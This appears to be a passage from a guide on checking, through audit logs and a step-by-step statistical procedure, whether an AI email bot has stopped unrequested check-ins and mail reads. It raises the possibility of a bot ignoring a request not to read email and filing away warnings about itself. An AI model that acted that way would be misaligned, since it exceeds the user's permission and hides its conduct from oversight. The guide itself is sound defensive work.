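Five quiet days are a better test of the proactive messages setting than of a chat message. The setting should either stop check-ins or fail to stop them, so the bot's old rate is the right comparison. A message asking the bot not to read email might work nine times out of ten. The bot would then send a check-in with a request about 0.062 times per day and have a 73% chance of passing the five-day test. The test would have to last 50 days to bring that chance down to 4.5%. For a mailbox that matters, removing the bot's access is more sensible than spending seven weeks finding out how well it follows instructions.

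### A procedure for checking

The following procedure needs a gateway, or a service whose audit log records reads. It works best with a spare account that contains only harmless messages, because the bot has to keep its access during the test. If the user has revoked that access, a log with no reads by the bot shows that it can't read the account, but not that the check-ins have stopped.

1. **Test the log.** Ask the bot to find a particular message, note the time, and look for the entry. This reveals the name under which the bot appears and how long entries take to arrive. If nothing appears within a day, that log can't answer the question.
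2. **Record a baseline.** Pause the routines of every bot on the account, since they all share the same connected apps. Keep a note of when anyone messages a bot. After a week, remove the requests that those messages explain and count the check-ins that remain. A user who has already found unwanted requests in a log can use that record and skip the wait.
3. **Apply one control.** Note the time and leave everything else unchanged. An administrator who changes four settings at once won't know which one worked, and may later turn that one back on. If the account is sensitive, it is better to apply them all and accept the uncertainty.
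4. **Watch for long enough.** Divide three by the number of check-ins per day in the baseline. The result is the number of quiet days after which an active bot would have only about a 5% chance of having gone unnoticed. Watch for at least a week in any case, so that the test includes a weekend.
5. **Test the log again.** Ask the bot to find another message. A login that has expired or a gateway that has crashed produces the same silence as a bot that has stopped.
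6. **Repeat the check after updates.** Developers can change when a bot wakes and what it does next without telling its users.

If the bot makes no check-ins during the baseline week, the user can't tell from a quiet week afterwards whether the control works. The user could extend the baseline or give the bot a job that makes check-ins more likely, such as tracking a project, without scheduling any routine.

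Repeating the whole procedure after every update isn't practical, because Profero counted about three updates a day. It makes more sense to repeat it after a major release, a change to the check-in settings or the connection of a new app, and to run an alert in between. The alert can report any request that arrives outside working hours when no routine is due. It should go directly to a person, because a bot that manages its user's inbox may file the warning away.
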